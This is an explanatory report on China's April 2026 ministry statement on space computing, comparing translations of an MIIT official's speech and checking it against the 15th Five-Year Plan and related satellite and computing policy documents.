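# China's April 2026 statement on space computing and the 15th Five-Year Plan

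## What is space computing, and who sets policy for it in China?

Space computing means processing and storing data on satellites instead of on the ground. Chinese officials call it *taikong suanli* (太空算力), "space computing power". On 3 April 2026 Zhao Ce, a deputy department director at the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), told a conference in Beijing that China would develop a space computing industry. On 12 March the National People's Congress, China's legislature, had approved the 15th Five-Year Plan, which sets the country's priorities from 2026 to 2030. To compare the speech with the plan, readers need to know what the term covers and how much an official of Zhao's rank can promise.

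The definition of space computing that Chinese reporters took from the conference came from Li Jie, a deputy director at one of the institutes of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank affiliated with MIIT. She is quoted in Zhou (2026), *将算力“搬”上天，我国加快太空算力产业生态培育*, as defining it as an information infrastructure in orbit with three parts: computing systems, data storage systems and high-speed data links. The links carry data between satellites and to the ground. Read strictly, the definition excludes a lone satellite that processes only its own images, but officials use the term more loosely and include such satellites.

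### Two uses

Space computing covers two activities. One is in-orbit processing, in which a satellite analyses data that it or a nearby satellite has collected and sends the result to Earth. The other is running orbital data centres, in which satellites receive requests from people on the ground, run an AI model and send back the answers.

The argument for in-orbit processing is that satellites produce so much data. EHangzhou's *Space-AI computing solutions paving way for faster smart tech development* (2026) includes an estimate that one remote-sensing (Earth-observing) satellite can generate about 0.1 petabyte (100 terabytes) a day. At that rate, more than 3,000 such satellites in 2032 would produce 300 petabytes a day. Orbital data centres are meant to address a shortage of electricity on the ground. *Evaluating Space-Based Data Center Architectures* (2026), from NSDPI, a national-security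 institute at the University of Virginia, presents them as a possible way to meet AI's demand for power, since satellites in low orbit can collect solar energy almost continuously.

Evidence that processing images on a satellite is useful is only weak evidence for orbital data centres, and vice versa, because the two have different alternatives. The alternative to processing images on board is sending them over a slow and intermittent radio link. The alternative to an orbital data centre is a building with a grid connection and a repair crew, so the orbital one has to be cheaper. For example, detecting a fire before the satellite's picture reaches the ground doesn't show how much it would cost to run a chatbot in orbit.

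Chinese statements often blur the two. Zhou tells lay readers that space computing amounts to "moving" data centres into space, and in the same sentence describes it as ending the routine in which satellites collect data for analysis on the ground. *人工智能与太空算力双向奔赴* (Yang, 2026) reports that Yu Guobin, a space official who spoke at the same conference, gave easing the pressure on ground computing as his first reason for space computing. Yet the services Yu promised were for disaster relief, ocean observation, aviation, shipping and polar research, where the attraction is satellite data and coverage of remote places, not cheap electricity.

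Some Chinese researchers distinguish more firmly between processing data from space and replacing data centres on the ground. Wang Jian directs Zhejiang Lab, the Hangzhou research institute behind a group of computing satellites named Three-Body. Tianjiangshuo (2026), in *China's Space Computing Push*, reports Wang's view that the goal is to use data produced in space that nobody could fully exploit before, not simply to relocate data centres. Wang still expects a big enough constellation to become comparable to data centres on the ground. Chen, Song and Zhang (2026), in *Seizing strategic high ground of space computing power*, say more bluntly that the core value of space computing lies in handling coverage gaps, limited data links and urgent tasks, not in replacing ground data centres. Companies have meanwhile begun to sell the kind of computing that ground data centres provide. CCPIT,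 China's trade-promotion council, relays a report that the Chengdu company ADAspace and an MIIT centre for small businesses have launched a space computing cloud service for enterprises.

### One image, two routes

Suppose a satellite photographs a forest where a fire has just started. Usually, the satellite stores the image on board until one of its operator's ground stations comes into view. Zhao Kuibo, an executive at Jiusheng Satellite, said a satellite typically has four to eight contacts with ground stations a day, each lasting five to ten minutes (Yang, 2025, *从“天数地算”到“天数天算” 算力新基建启航太空新时代*). That gives 20 to 80 minutes of contact a day, with gaps of three to six hours if the contacts are evenly spaced.

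When the satellite comes within range of a ground station, it sends as much data as it can. Zhao Kuibo put the usual volume at 200 to 500 gigabytes a day, which is roughly one gigabit a second at the midpoint of each range. The picture of the fire is sent along with everything else the camera has taken since the last contact, and whatever does not fit waits for the next one. The station then forwards the data to a processing centre, where software corrects the image and a program or an analyst has to check it for smoke before anyone can call the fire brigade.

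The severity of the bottleneck depends on whose figure for data collection is used. If 100 terabytes are collected a day, a downlink of 500 gigabytes would carry 0.5 per cent of the data. Zhao Kuibo instead made a comparison with the American imaging company Planet Labs, which can in theory collect over 2 terabytes a day. But that figure covers Planet's whole constellation, while the downlink figure is for a single satellite, so the comparison doesn't establish a shortfall. Satellites can plausibly collect more than they can send down, but these numbers don't show how much more.

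With in-orbit processing, a computer on the satellite runs an image-recognition model on the picture soon after the camera takes it. If that computer is too weak, the satellite can send the picture by laser link to a neighbouring satellite with a more powerful one. The model detects the fire and produces a short alert with a position, a time and perhaps a small cut-out of the image. At one gigabit a second, a 10-gigabyte picture would take 80 seconds to send to the ground, and a 10-kilobyte alert would take less than a thousandth of a second.

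The alert still has to reach the ground. A satellite over the open ocean with no station in view must hold a tiny message as long as a huge one, unless it can pass the message by laser to another satellite that has a station below it. The on-board computer removes the queue for the downlink and the work at the processing centre, but removing the wait for a station requires a network of satellites. Officials and experts cited in *Nation to advance space computing industry amid global race for tech edge* (Ma, 2026) expect processing time to fall from several hours to seconds. The satellites would need the links in Li's definition as well as the chips for the fire brigade to notice the difference.

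### Who does what

No single body runs space computing in China. MIIT comes closest on the computing side. The introduction to an English translation of MIIT's *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology 2022 Annual Budget* (2022) lists the ministry's responsibilities as including industrial policy, telecommunications, radio frequencies and "military-civil fusion", the policy of joining civilian and defence development. At least two MIIT departments sponsor space computing. Zhao Ce's department handles the development of information and communications, and the electronic information department backs a separate space computing committee at the China Computer Industry Association, according to *China is creating an institutional framework for a breakthrough in space computing* (2026).

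MIIT also has direct power over satellites, because they need its permission to transmit. China Electronics News' *中计协太空计算工作委员会首次专家研讨会召开* (2026) appeared beside a report on a launch of internet satellites that June, for which the ministry had coordinated the frequencies and issued the radio licences. Anyone who wants to operate a computing constellation from China will need the same permissions.

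CAICT supplies research and brings companies together. Ma (2026) reported in *China's first Space Computing Professional Committee established*, on the day of Zhao's speech, that CAICT initiated the industry body to which the committee belongs. CAICT staff also supply much of what the Chinese press prints about space computing, including the definition and several of the claimed advantages. They know the field, but their forecasts deserve some caution because they also have a committee to promote.

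The China National Space Administration (CNSA) is responsible for spacecraft and rockets. It is housed with SASTIND, which oversees the defence industry, and reports list the same officials under either name. For example, Yang gives Yu Guobin a post in CNSA's commercial space department, while *China starts feasibility study for space-based intelligent computing constellation* (2026) gives Yu the same post at SASTIND. This body, under either name, leads the state's feasibility study for a computing constellation.

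CNSA created the commercial space department only in late 2025, when China already had more than 600 commercial space companies, according to Xinhua's *China's space authority sets up new department to oversee commercial space sector* (2025). CNSA's *Action Plan to Promote the High-Quality and Safe Development of Commercial Spaceflight* (2025) sets out its programme for these companies, which covers access to state test sites, launch licensing, debris, insurance and investment. The plan lists communications, navigation and high-resolution imaging constellations for support, and separately lists new fields ranging from space tourism to biopharmaceuticals. Neither list includes computing, although CNSA was studying a computing constellation less than five months later.

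Much of the practical help comes from local governments. Blaine Curcio, a consultant on the Chinese space industry, told a US congressional commission that Songjiang, a district of Shanghai, offers 10,000 yuan for every kilogram of satellite launched, up to 500,000 yuan per satellite a year, as well as grants for offices, test rooms and insurance (Curcio, 2025, *China’s Commercial Space Industry and Supply Chains*). CNSA's action plan encourages such efforts but warns local governments against building the same things twice. Beijing may be doing so anyway, as it has two new space computing centres that both work on chips for use in orbit. Cislunar Space (2026) describes a research institute in the suburb of Yizhuang, and Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Space Computing Innovation Center Unveiled* (2026) announces a centre across the city in Haidian about a month later.

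State companies remain the strongest in the sector. In Curcio's account, they employ tens of thousands of engineers, and private firms avoid competing with them too directly for fear of political trouble. Private companies are numerous, with about 50 in the launch business alone, but they depend more on free land, subsidised factories and investors' money than on contracts, because officials like to fund supply but seldom buy the product. Nominally commercial projects can also be state-funded, such as the Thousand Sails internet constellation, whose money comes from the Shanghai government and the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

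### Plans, notices, budgets and speeches

A five-year plan is the state's list of priorities for the economy and society. China has made such plans since 1953 but had no law on how to make them until 12 March 2026, the day the legislature approved the current plan. Wei (2026), in *Law on National Development Plans*, compares the law's successive drafts with the adopted text. Under Article 4 of the law, the plan states the country's strategic intentions, sets the priorities of government work and guides the conduct of everyone else. The Communist Party's Central Committee first issues proposals, the State Council (the cabinet) organises the drafting, and the legislature approves the result. The legislature's standing committee must approve any later change.

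The plan is too general to implement on its own. Article 22 obliges every ministry and region to draw up its own arrangements, Article 24 requires national sector plans to follow the main plan, and Article 26 requires the same of policies generally. Provinces must send their draft plans to the central planning department, which checks them against the national one. The research firm China Policy argues in *Two Sessions* (2026) that the purpose is to centralise power by stopping ministries and local leaders from habitually rewriting plans to suit themselves. Article 34 provides some enforcement by counting progress on the plan in each department's performance assessment.

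Sector plans come below the national plan. The five-year plan for Zhao's field, the information and communications industry, is *信息通信行业发展“十五五”规划* (2026), which appeared in September and cites the national plan as its basis. It turns broad aims into numerical targets. For example, industry revenue should rise from 3.8 trillion yuan in 2025 to 4.1 trillion in 2030, and new large data centres should use less than 1.2 units of electricity for each unit that reaches the computers, down from 1.25.

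Ministries then issue their own documents, which differ in force. Measures (*banfa*) set procedures. In 2025 MIIT adopted provisional measures on how Chinese satellite operators settle frequency conflicts among themselves. MIIT's *提升国内卫星网络协调效率 促进商业航天发展* (2025) describes the survey of several dozen operators, the trial and the public consultation that preceded them. A notice gives instructions to named recipients, and an outsider can check afterwards whether they complied. For instance, MIIT's *工业和信息化部关于印发《算力互联互通行动计划》的通知* (2025) sent an action plan for linking up computing power to the provincial authorities and the big state telecoms companies.

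In *China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), the US Congressional Research Service expects the industries and technologies featured in the plan to receive preferential finance. Article 27 directs central funds first to the plan's major tasks and projects, but leaves the management and use of those funds to budget law. A project in the plan therefore has a claim on funding, but the money must still be budgeted.

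A speech by a deputy department director ranks below all of these. It does not bind companies or provinces, and it releases no funds. It is useful as advance notice because the speaker's department may write the later documents, and Zhao did mention policy measures still to come. More senior officials can also describe the policy differently. On 21 April Zhang Yunming, a vice minister at MIIT, discussed space computing at a State Council press conference. The headline of GMT8 Press' *Support the advance research of space computing power technology* (2026) describes a more modest commitment, to support advance research.

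## What did the ministry say in April 2026?

Zhao Ce spoke on Friday 3 April at the 2026 Space Computing Industry Conference in the Beijing Economic-Technological Development Area, better known as Yizhuang. CAICT's new industry committee held its founding ceremony at the same event, and much of the audience therefore had a stake in the technology.

The ministry followed on 7 April with a post on its WeChat account. According to Global Times (2026), the post cited a China Central Television report, so it is no more reliable on Zhao's wording than other press reports. The best evidence of his wording is a Chinese sentence that Xinhua's reporter put in quotation marks.

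### One sentence, several translations

In that sentence from Zhou's report, Zhao promises that the ministry will plan systematically, prepare ahead, cultivate the industry more deeply and work with others on the hard problems. He says it will push the industry forward in a *zhashi youxu* (扎实有序) way. *Zhashi* means solid, as in thorough or down to earth, and *youxu* means orderly, which in Chinese planning often implies that the state will control the pace.

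English-language outlets translated the phrase in three ways. The best-known translation comes from a report by Xinhua's English service, which the state broadcaster CGTN carried as *China steps up space computing industry development* (2026).

| Account | Date | Form | Manner of development |
|---|---|---|---|
| CGTN, from Xinhua | 4 April | English paraphrase | "systematic and orderly" |
| Global Times, from Securities Times | 7 April | English paraphrase | "steadily and orderly" |
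| Ma | 10 April | Quotation in English | "solid and orderly" |
| Zhou | 10 April | Quotation in Chinese | 扎实有序 |

Ma's translation is the closest. Zhao called the planning "systematic", while Xinhua's English version applied the word to the industry's development. The difference is minor, since an industry that grows under systematic planning presumably grows somewhat systematically.

The difference in the verb matters more. Xinhua's English report has China "accelerating" the industry's development, which would make a reader think that a build-out was already gathering pace. Zhao's Chinese is closer to a promise of groundwork. In the quotation, he says the ministry *will* push the industry forward (*tuidong*), with no mention of speed. Elsewhere in the speech he did talk about going faster, but in cultivating an "industry ecosystem", meaning roughly the suppliers, customers and services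 that an industry needs around it.

Ma's quotation is also incomplete. It leaves out Zhao's promise to prepare ahead (*qianzhan buju*, literally "forward-looking layout"), which Global Times kept. Without it, Zhao sounds more focused on building an industry now than he was, and readers miss a link to what a vice minister said later in the month.

Translation also affects a claim that often appears alongside the speech. Global Times, citing the ministry's post, reported that China is the first country to operate a networked constellation of computing satellites. In Ma's article of 10 April, the CAICT researcher Xie Lina says only that China is "among the first". Zhou's Chinese uses *shuaixian* (率先), "taking the lead in", which a translator could fairly translate either way. Zhao himself claimed less. According to GMT8 Press' *Locking in the global "top echelon"* (2026), he said that China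 had begun building and testing space computing networks, that experimental satellites had been checked in orbit, and that work on running large AI models there was progressing.

### Advantages and difficulties

In every full account of the speech, Zhao named three advantages of space computing: real-time processing in orbit, low-cost energy and wide-area coverage. According to the Chinese reports and Ma's report from the day of the conference, he said these would help China develop energy in space, cover more territory, resist interference and extend the uses of its networks. He said this gave the technology "strategic value" as well as commercial prospects.

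Xinhua's English report omitted the part about interference, which Ma translated as "anti-jamming". The Chinese term, *kang ganrao* (抗干扰), covers both deliberate jamming and the ordinary interference that satellite operators cause one another, and Zhao didn't say which he meant. A military reading is possible, especially given the word "strategic" nearby, but it is an inference. Yang Liang, chief engineer of the Xi'an Microelectronics Technology Institute, made a more explicit security argument in the same coverage, telling reporters that space computing mattered for data security and for leadership in AI.

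Zhao listed chip performance, communication between satellites, power supply and heat as difficulties, so energy is on both of his lists. Sunlight in orbit is free, but a satellite has to carry the panels that collect it and the equipment that delivers steady power to the chips. "Low-cost energy" describes the sunlight, and Zhao gave no figure for the cost of the electricity.

Zhao was more careful about heat than many of the people around him. In the published accounts, he listed it among the problems and never among the advantages. Li Jie of CAICT, by contrast, counted the deep cold of space as a resource that orbital computers could exploit. Xie Lina said that they would need no energy-intensive air or water cooling, and CGTN (2026) wrote in an explainer the day after the speech that satellites shed heat more effectively in a vacuum. The engineers agree with Zhao. Liu Yaoqi, a researcher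 at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' computing institute, told Zhou that air cooling does not work in a vacuum, so designers have to rely on more complicated liquid loops whose pumps and channels need extensive testing. Lu Jianhua, a Tsinghua University professor who runs a state laboratory for satellite networks, said more bluntly in Yang's China Securities Journal article that nobody should rush to launch satellites before settling the heat question.

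Zhao did not list the cost of getting to orbit among the difficulties, although Zhou's article describes it as an important bottleneck for large Chinese constellations. Zhao mentioned launch technology only as one of the fields that space computing draws on, together with satellite manufacturing and the four problem areas. The omission may reflect the division of labour in Beijing, where CNSA is responsible for rockets and MIIT for chips and communications.

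### Whose reasons are they?

Coverage of the speech commonly gives three reasons for the rise of space computing: AI's demand for computing power, progress in reusable rockets, and the shortage of energy and land for data centres on the ground. CGTN's explainer opens with the ministry's pledge and, three sentences later, lists all three reasons without attributing them to anyone. Anyone reading quickly would assume the list came from the ministry, and this is the most likely origin of the belief that it did.

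Zhao described the background differently. In GMT8 Press' summary, he said that a new technological revolution was deepening, that breakthroughs in fields such as AI and aerospace were coming faster, and that countries were competing over the industries of the future. Progress in AI is different from a shortage of computing for AI. A country might want to put new AI models on satellites because they have become good enough to be useful there, even if its data centres have electricity to spare.

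Yu Guobin of CNSA made the energy argument at length, and Li Jie said that computing in orbit could supplement energy supplies on the ground. Yang's article made it too, but as the reporter's own explanation. Ma came closest to attributing it to the ministry, writing that "officials and experts" had said satellites overcome the "limitations of energy and space faced by ground-based data centers". CGTN had used the same ten words six days earlier without attributing them to anyone. Either Ma borrowed them or both outlets worked from a common text, so they can't be attributed to Zhao. Zhao did say that energy in orbit is cheap, which is consistent with the argument, but he did not claim that China's data centres are running out of energy.

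The closest thing to an official statement on AI demand is in China Electronics News, a newspaper that MIIT supervises. *“天降算力”还需多久？* (2026) opens with the argument that computing demand is growing exponentially and supply on the ground is falling short, before reporting what the ministry's officials said. The newspaper's reporter made that argument, not Zhao, though the ministry evidently doesn't mind it.

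The evidence is weakest for reusable rockets, which no account of the speech has Zhao mentioning. Zhou's article cites Zhang Xiaodong, who designs the Zhuque-3 rocket at the private company LandSpace, as saying that Chinese reusable rockets were still some way from routine use. Two months later, Global Times' *Chinese cities make forays into space computing* (2026) cited Xie Lina as saying that companies were working on reusable rockets to bring launch costs down. Both were describing unfinished work, whereas CGTN wrote of "breakthroughs" that were already driving the industry.

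### The promised measures

Yang gives the fullest list of what the ministry said it would do, and CGTN adds the last item below.

- Organise a study of how the technology is evolving and where the industry is heading.
- Plan policies to guide the building and use of space computing, and strengthen the arrangements that support them.
- Promote research and development on radiation-resistant chips for satellites and on laser links between satellites, and improve Chinese capability across the whole stack of hardware and software.
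- Look for uses in the real-time processing of satellite images, in improving communications, and in positioning and timing data. This includes trying out services that combine communications, navigation, remote sensing and computing.
- Support the processing of data in orbit for emergency communications and for the "low-altitude economy", the Chinese term for businesses built on drones and other low-flying aircraft.
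- Combine computing with satellite internet.
- Support "qualified localities" in entering the industry in line with local conditions.

Zhao probably expected the first space computing to process satellite data or serve places without a ground network. Every use on this list depends on data that satellites collect or relay, or on reaching such places, and none depends on cheap electricity. If the ministry had been preparing to move ordinary AI workloads into space, the list would probably include at least one trial in which a satellite did work that a data centre does today. According to Yang, Zhao hoped that real applications would speed up technical improvement and the flow of revenue, which suggests that he saw the trials partly as a way of finding customers.

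Most of the verbs are noncommittal. The ministry will "promote", "explore" and "support", and it will only *mouhua* (谋划), or think through and plan, the policies. Ma's article opens with the stronger claim that China is "set to roll out policies". That may prove right, since ministries usually plan policies in order to issue them, but Zhao didn't say when they would appear or what legal form they would take. Xinhua's English version was weaker than the Chinese. It said that more efforts "should be made" to plan such measures, while Yang reports the ministry saying what it *will* do.

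Zhou, Yang and Ma all omit the support for localities. The English word "qualified" probably translates a stock phrase, *you tiaojian de difang* (有条件的地方), which refers to places that have the means, rather than places that Beijing would certify. Another MIIT official used that phrase later in April about support centres for small businesses. Zhao didn't offer local governments central funds, and on this reading he was telling them that they could go ahead if they had the companies and the money, with a mild warning to the rest.

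Zhao offered no funds. The published accounts of his speech don't mention a budget, a number of satellites, a target for computing capacity or a deadline. They also don't report him citing the 15th Five-Year Plan, although the legislature had approved it only three weeks before. Reporters may have cut a reference to the plan as routine, so its absence is weak evidence that he didn't mention it. Still, Zhao is not on record as saying that the speech carried out the plan, so anyone who describes it that way is making the connection themselves.

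The two market forecasts quoted alongside the speech came from other sources, and neither is a government target. Xinhua's *From ground to orbit* (2026) reports a preliminary estimate by CAICT that China's space computing industry will exceed 250 billion yuan, about $36.6 billion, by 2030. Ma quotes the market research firm BIS Research, which expects the global market for data centres in orbit to reach $39.09 billion in 2035 after growing by 67.4 per cent a year. At that rate, the world market would be about $3 billion in 2030, so CAICT's figure for China alone is about twelve times larger. The two forecasts must cover different things, and CAICT's may well include satellites, launches and services on the ground.

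### What the vice minister added

Vice Minister Zhang Yunming's press conference on 21 April was about industry in the first quarter, and China Electronics News' transcript shows that space computing was only a small part of it. A reporter asked about the state of China's computing industry and a scheme to give small businesses cheaper access to computing power. Zhang's reply was almost entirely about computers on the ground. He said China's AI computing capacity was 1,882 exaflops at the end of March (an exaflop is a billion billion operations a second), and described more than 70 high-capacity data routes between computing hubs and efforts to build data centres near renewable power.

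Zhang gave space computing one sentence, saying the ministry would support forward-looking research on the technology and promote the industry's development in an orderly way. He placed it under innovation in the computing supply chain, directly after a remark about improving technical standards. He kept Zhao's word "orderly" but dropped "solid", and he mentioned research before industry.

Both "advance research" in the GMT8 Press headline and "forward-looking research" in the text beneath it translate *qianzhanxing yanjiu* (前瞻性研究), research on something whose time has not yet come. Zhao used nearly the same word as *qianzhanxing* in the promise to prepare ahead, which Ma's translation lost. With that phrase restored, the two officials sound closer than they do in English, though their emphasis still differs. Zhao had told an industry audience about chips, trial uses and an ecosystem of companies,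 while Zhang, speaking for the ministry to the national press, began with the need for more research.

Other answers at the press conference suggest that space computing was not yet a priority for the ministry as a whole. Asked about future industries, Zhang gave quantum technology and low-carbon hydrogen as examples of fields in which the ministry had set research challenges. Xie Cun, who heads Zhao's own department, named 6G and the next generation of the internet as the frontier technologies it was working on. Neither mentioned space computing, though both could easily have done so. This is only weak evidence, because officials at such events answer the questions they get.

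A week later China Electronics News printed Zhang's sentence and Zhao's one after the other, without suggesting that they disagreed. By then a merged version was already circulating. On 26 April Xinhua reported that the ministry would support forward-looking research, as Zhang had said, and promote radiation-resistant chips and laser links, as Zhao had said. Xinhua also said the ministry planned to "gradually" establish standards for hardware, software, networking and security. None of the accounts of Zhao's speech include that pledge, and Zhang had spoken only of standards for computing in general. The closest match is the new industry committee's programme, which Ma had described on 3 April as covering hardware, software, networking and operations. In June a Global Times article about cities opening their own space computing centres repeated the merged version as the ministry's pledge.

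## What does the 15th Five-Year Plan say about computing in space?

None of the 62 chapters in the plan's final text mentions space computing (*taikong suanli*) by name. *Taikong*, the word for outer space, occurs only in a sentence on space defence. The plan does have passages on satellites, rockets and data centres that would help anyone trying to put computers in orbit. Its closest reference to the idea itself is a single character, *suan* (算, "computing"), in an item on satellite internet.

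### Missing from an open list

Chapter 5 covers the industries the state wants to grow. Aerospace is among the "emerging industries", along with robots, new materials and electric cars, all of which already have sizeable markets. A separate list of "future industries" has quantum technology, biomanufacturing, hydrogen and fusion energy, brain-computer interfaces, embodied AI (robots and other machines with bodies) and 6G. Space computing would belong with the future industries, but it is not listed.

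Space computing could still gain official status later without an amendment to the plan. The list ends with *deng* (等), "and so on", and the same section calls for officials to keep identifying future industries and to adjust the selection over time. Chapter 8 also provides for a national list of critical and emerging technologies.

The drafters had probably heard of the idea. On 29 January, six weeks before the plan was approved, the state-owned China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation (CASC) set out its own programmes for 2026–2030 at a conference in Shanghai. According to Chinascope's *China Unveils “Space+” Future Industry Plans Under the 15th Five-Year Plan*, one programme would cultivate future industries such as "space digital-intelligence infrastructure". CNSA and the body that supervises central state companies guided the conference.

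The plan also includes speculative projects. Box 8 lists a defence against near-Earth asteroids and an international research station on the Moon, both at the stage of *lunzheng* (论证), studying whether and how to proceed. Chapter 14 proposes exploring "offshore" computing facilities, probably meaning data centres for foreign customers' data. A computing constellation at the study stage would have fitted in with these. CNSA's study may have started too late to be included. According to Science and Technology Daily's report on the April conference, the study had so far held only a kick-off meeting and a meeting of experts.

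### Lighter satellites and reusable rockets

The plan has 23 boxes, most of which list projects and technologies in more detail than the surrounding chapters. The commercial space item in Box 3 calls for technical work on high-power energy systems, general-purpose satellite computers, rocket structures, the joint design of satellites and rockets, and reusable launch. It also calls for more capacity to mass-produce satellites and rockets and to launch them commercially.

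In the Chinese sentence, the energy systems, computers and rocket structures all come before the word *qinglianghua* (轻量化), "making lighter", which most naturally applies to all three. On that reading, the plan calls for existing kinds of equipment to weigh less so that a rocket can carry more of it. This makes the mention of energy systems and computers weaker evidence of plans for an orbital data centre than it first appears.

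The word for "general-purpose", *tongyong* (通用), is ambiguous too. It can mean "common", as in a part that fits many models. Every satellite needs a computer to control its position, manage its batteries and take commands from the ground, and a company that makes satellites by the hundred would want the same one in all of them. Since the rest of the item is about weight and mass production, the term is at least as likely to mean a standard control computer as an AI server.

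High-power energy systems are more directly relevant to space computing, because a satellite full of AI chips needs far more electricity than one that mostly takes pictures. But radar satellites, broadband satellites and electric thrusters also need a lot of power, so this item is not evidence that China plans to build orbital data centres.

The support for reusable rockets and mass production affects the cost of any satellite, not just those used for computing. Box 8 also calls for China to "develop" (*yanzhi*, 研制) a reusable heavy rocket, a firmer commitment than studying the case for one. It lists the rocket under deep-space exploration, next to the Moon station, and gives no date. Computing in orbit might eventually benefit from the rocket and from the "world-class" commercial launch site that Box 11 promises for the island province of Hainan, but the plan includes both for other purposes.

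### One character on satellite internet

Box 7, on new infrastructure, lists computing and satellites next to each other. The first item is the national integrated computing network, a project to link China's data centres so that operators can schedule work across the country. This item calls for new facilities for supercomputing, general computing and AI, more public cloud services, a platform to monitor and schedule computing power, and standards for how computers join the network and pool their capacity. Chapter 7 pairs the network with "East Data, West Computing", a programme that sends computing work from China's crowded east to its energy-rich west.

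All of this concerns computing on the ground. A satellite could in principle join the network once the standards exist, but the item doesn't include plans for one.

The second item, satellite internet, covers building, supporting and protecting constellations, finding customers at home and abroad, and sharing remote-sensing satellites and their data. It ends with a call for a service system that unites air, space and ground and combines communication, navigation, sensing and computing (*tong dao gan suan*, 通导感算).

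This is the plan's most direct support for space computing, because it makes computing one of the functions of a service that depends on satellites. But the phrase doesn't specify where the computing happens, so a data centre in Guizhou that analysed satellite images would satisfy it. The main text of Chapter 7 is also narrower than the box, as it calls for communication, navigation and remote-sensing satellites but not computing satellites.

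Even so, the phrase is the best textual link between the plan and Zhao's speech, because he promised trials of services that combine the same four functions. He may have been using a stock phrase rather than carrying out Box 7. But if his department ever has to show that space computing has a basis in the plan, it will probably cite this passage.

The plan also sets goals that in-orbit processing could help meet. Chapter 53 calls for real-time, all-weather disaster monitoring and early warning, and Box 23 calls for a data platform to improve forecasts of floods, earthquakes and other hazards. Satellites that detect fires or floods by processing their data onboard would help, but the plan does not specify how the warnings should be produced.

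### AI's computers stay on the ground

Chapter 12 covers the supply of computing power and addresses AI's demand for electricity through better siting. Data centres are to cluster at national hubs, and planners are to locate computing and green power together. Other areas may develop computing "moderately" if they have the means and their users need fast responses. Chapter 47 adds that computing facilities should use energy more efficiently.

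The plan is cautious even about conventional projects. It calls for officials to study the case (*lunzheng*) for very large AI computing clusters, as it does for the Moon station. The chapter does not include the argument that computing must move to orbit because ground data centres are running out of power and land.

If Chapter 12 succeeds, cheap green power and a well-run network would reduce the shortage that orbital data centres are meant to relieve, weakening the case for building them. The case for in-orbit processing would change little, because it rests on slow downlinks. Two of the chapter's measures could help both kinds of space computing. Government departments are to buy computing as a service and rent capacity, which a satellite operator could in principle supply. The state is also to foster Chinese hardware and software that work together, an aim Zhao also set for space computing.

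### How much a mention is worth

Chapter 62 separates the plan's tasks by how firmly the state will pursue them. Officials must assign responsibility for binding targets, public services, environmental protection and security. For industrial development, they are to create a favourable policy, institutional and legal environment. Commercial space is an industry, so the item in Box 3 seems intended more to encourage companies than to direct a ministry. None of the 20 headline indicators in Box 1 measures satellites or computing capacity.

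Being mentioned in the plan still helps a field get funding. Financial policy must "actively support" the plan's priority areas, and under Chapter 62, projects are to follow the plan, funds and other resources are to follow the projects, and supervision is to follow both. Companies therefore have a reason to present computing satellites as part of satellite internet or commercial space, which are in the plan, rather than as space computing, which isn't.

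### What "orderly" means

Zhao and Vice Minister Zhang both promised that space computing would develop in an orderly (*youxu*) way. The Chinese word occurs dozens of times in the plan, and those uses show what officials mean by it better than the English translation does.

Chapter 2 describes the general aim, which is for the state to build a "unified, open, competitive, and orderly market system". This translation is from EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, which comes from a technical-assistance project on Chinese legal reform. The Chinese text goes on to describe an economy that is both free enough to be lively and well managed.

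Chapter 4 is more specific about management. Its section on the "healthy and orderly" development of industry calls for early warnings of excess capacity, controls on capacity, action on prices and self-discipline by companies. These measures target *neijuan* (内卷, "involution"), destructive competition in which too many firms make the same thing and cut prices until hardly any of them earn a profit.

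The plan warns against building infrastructure too early. Chapter 7 opens with the principle that infrastructure should be built moderately, but not excessively, ahead of need. Chapter 16 applies this principle to public money, where governments should avoid premature construction and investment that brings no return. Chapter 12 calls for the "orderly" building of computing facilities under coordinated planning.

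These passages support reading "orderly" as a call for restraint. When officials use the word about a fashionable technology, they are warning provinces and companies not to rush in. Beijing's two overlapping space computing centres are an early example of what such a warning would target.

But the plan also uses *youxu* for some of the largest construction projects in the country, so the word does not necessarily signal restraint. Box 5 calls for "orderly" progress on the hydropower project on the lower Yarlung Tsangpo in Tibet and on coastal nuclear power, which is to reach about 110 gigawatts of operating capacity. MIIT's sectoral five-year plan, *信息通信行业发展“十五五”规划*, calls for the "orderly" deployment of AI clusters with 10,000, 100,000 or more chips. It projects that China's AI computing capacity will rise from 1,590 exaflops in 2025 to 9,800 in 2030, or about 44 per cent a year.

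The intended pace therefore depends on the words and numbers around *youxu* ("in an orderly way") rather than on the adverb itself. Nuclear power is to advance "actively" as well as in an orderly way, and it has a target. By contrast, Chapter 4 uses *youxu* for closing outdated factories. Zhao and Zhang gave no target for space computing.

Chapter 5 calls for the "healthy and orderly" development of the drone-based low-altitude economy, much as Zhao did for space computing. The plan also includes an item in Box 3 for low-altitude aircraft and another in Box 7 for their landing sites and navigation, and it promises legislation for the industry. Officials clearly want that industry to grow, and want to control how it does. The plan has no such items or promise of legislation for space computing.

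The plan also treats satellites and computing differently. Chapter 7 says low-orbit satellite internet should "accelerate", while Chapter 12 says computing facilities should be "orderly". Space computing involves both, and the two MIIT officials used the computing term, "orderly", to describe it. According to GMT8 Press, Zhang said of computing in general that the ministry would guide construction in an orderly way according to demand. Computing in orbit has few customers so far, so if the ministry applies the same rule there, building will start slowly.

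On balance, the wording is better read for now as restraint than as encouragement, but the restraint applies only to construction. Both officials encouraged research, and there is no glut of orbital computing to curb. Encouragement would become the better reading only if China set a capacity target or used the word "accelerate" in a formal document. A quota or special approval procedure for computing satellites would indicate much stricter restraint than anything in the plan.

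### CNSA's plan for commercial space

CNSA's action plan for commercial space, which dates from 18 November 2025 and runs to 2027, is more practical than the five-year plan. Its 22 measures include opening civilian space research projects to companies, setting up a national fund for commercial space and encouraging government departments to buy from the sector. Developers of commercial satellites will no longer need a licence for weapons research and production.

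Both plans include reusable rockets, constellations and larger-scale production. The five-year plan also covers high-power energy systems and on-board computers, which are absent from CNSA's plan. CNSA does encourage local governments to set up innovation centres for "smart satellites" (智能卫星). The term could cover satellites that process their own data, but the plan doesn't define it.

The two plans describe combined services slightly differently. CNSA's plan, from November, supports applications that integrate communication, navigation and remote sensing. The five-year plan, from March, adds computing. That addition is a single Chinese character, and it is only weak evidence that space computing won official acceptance over the winter. CASC's announcement in January is consistent with such a change, but different people drafted the two documents, and the national plan covers computing anyway.

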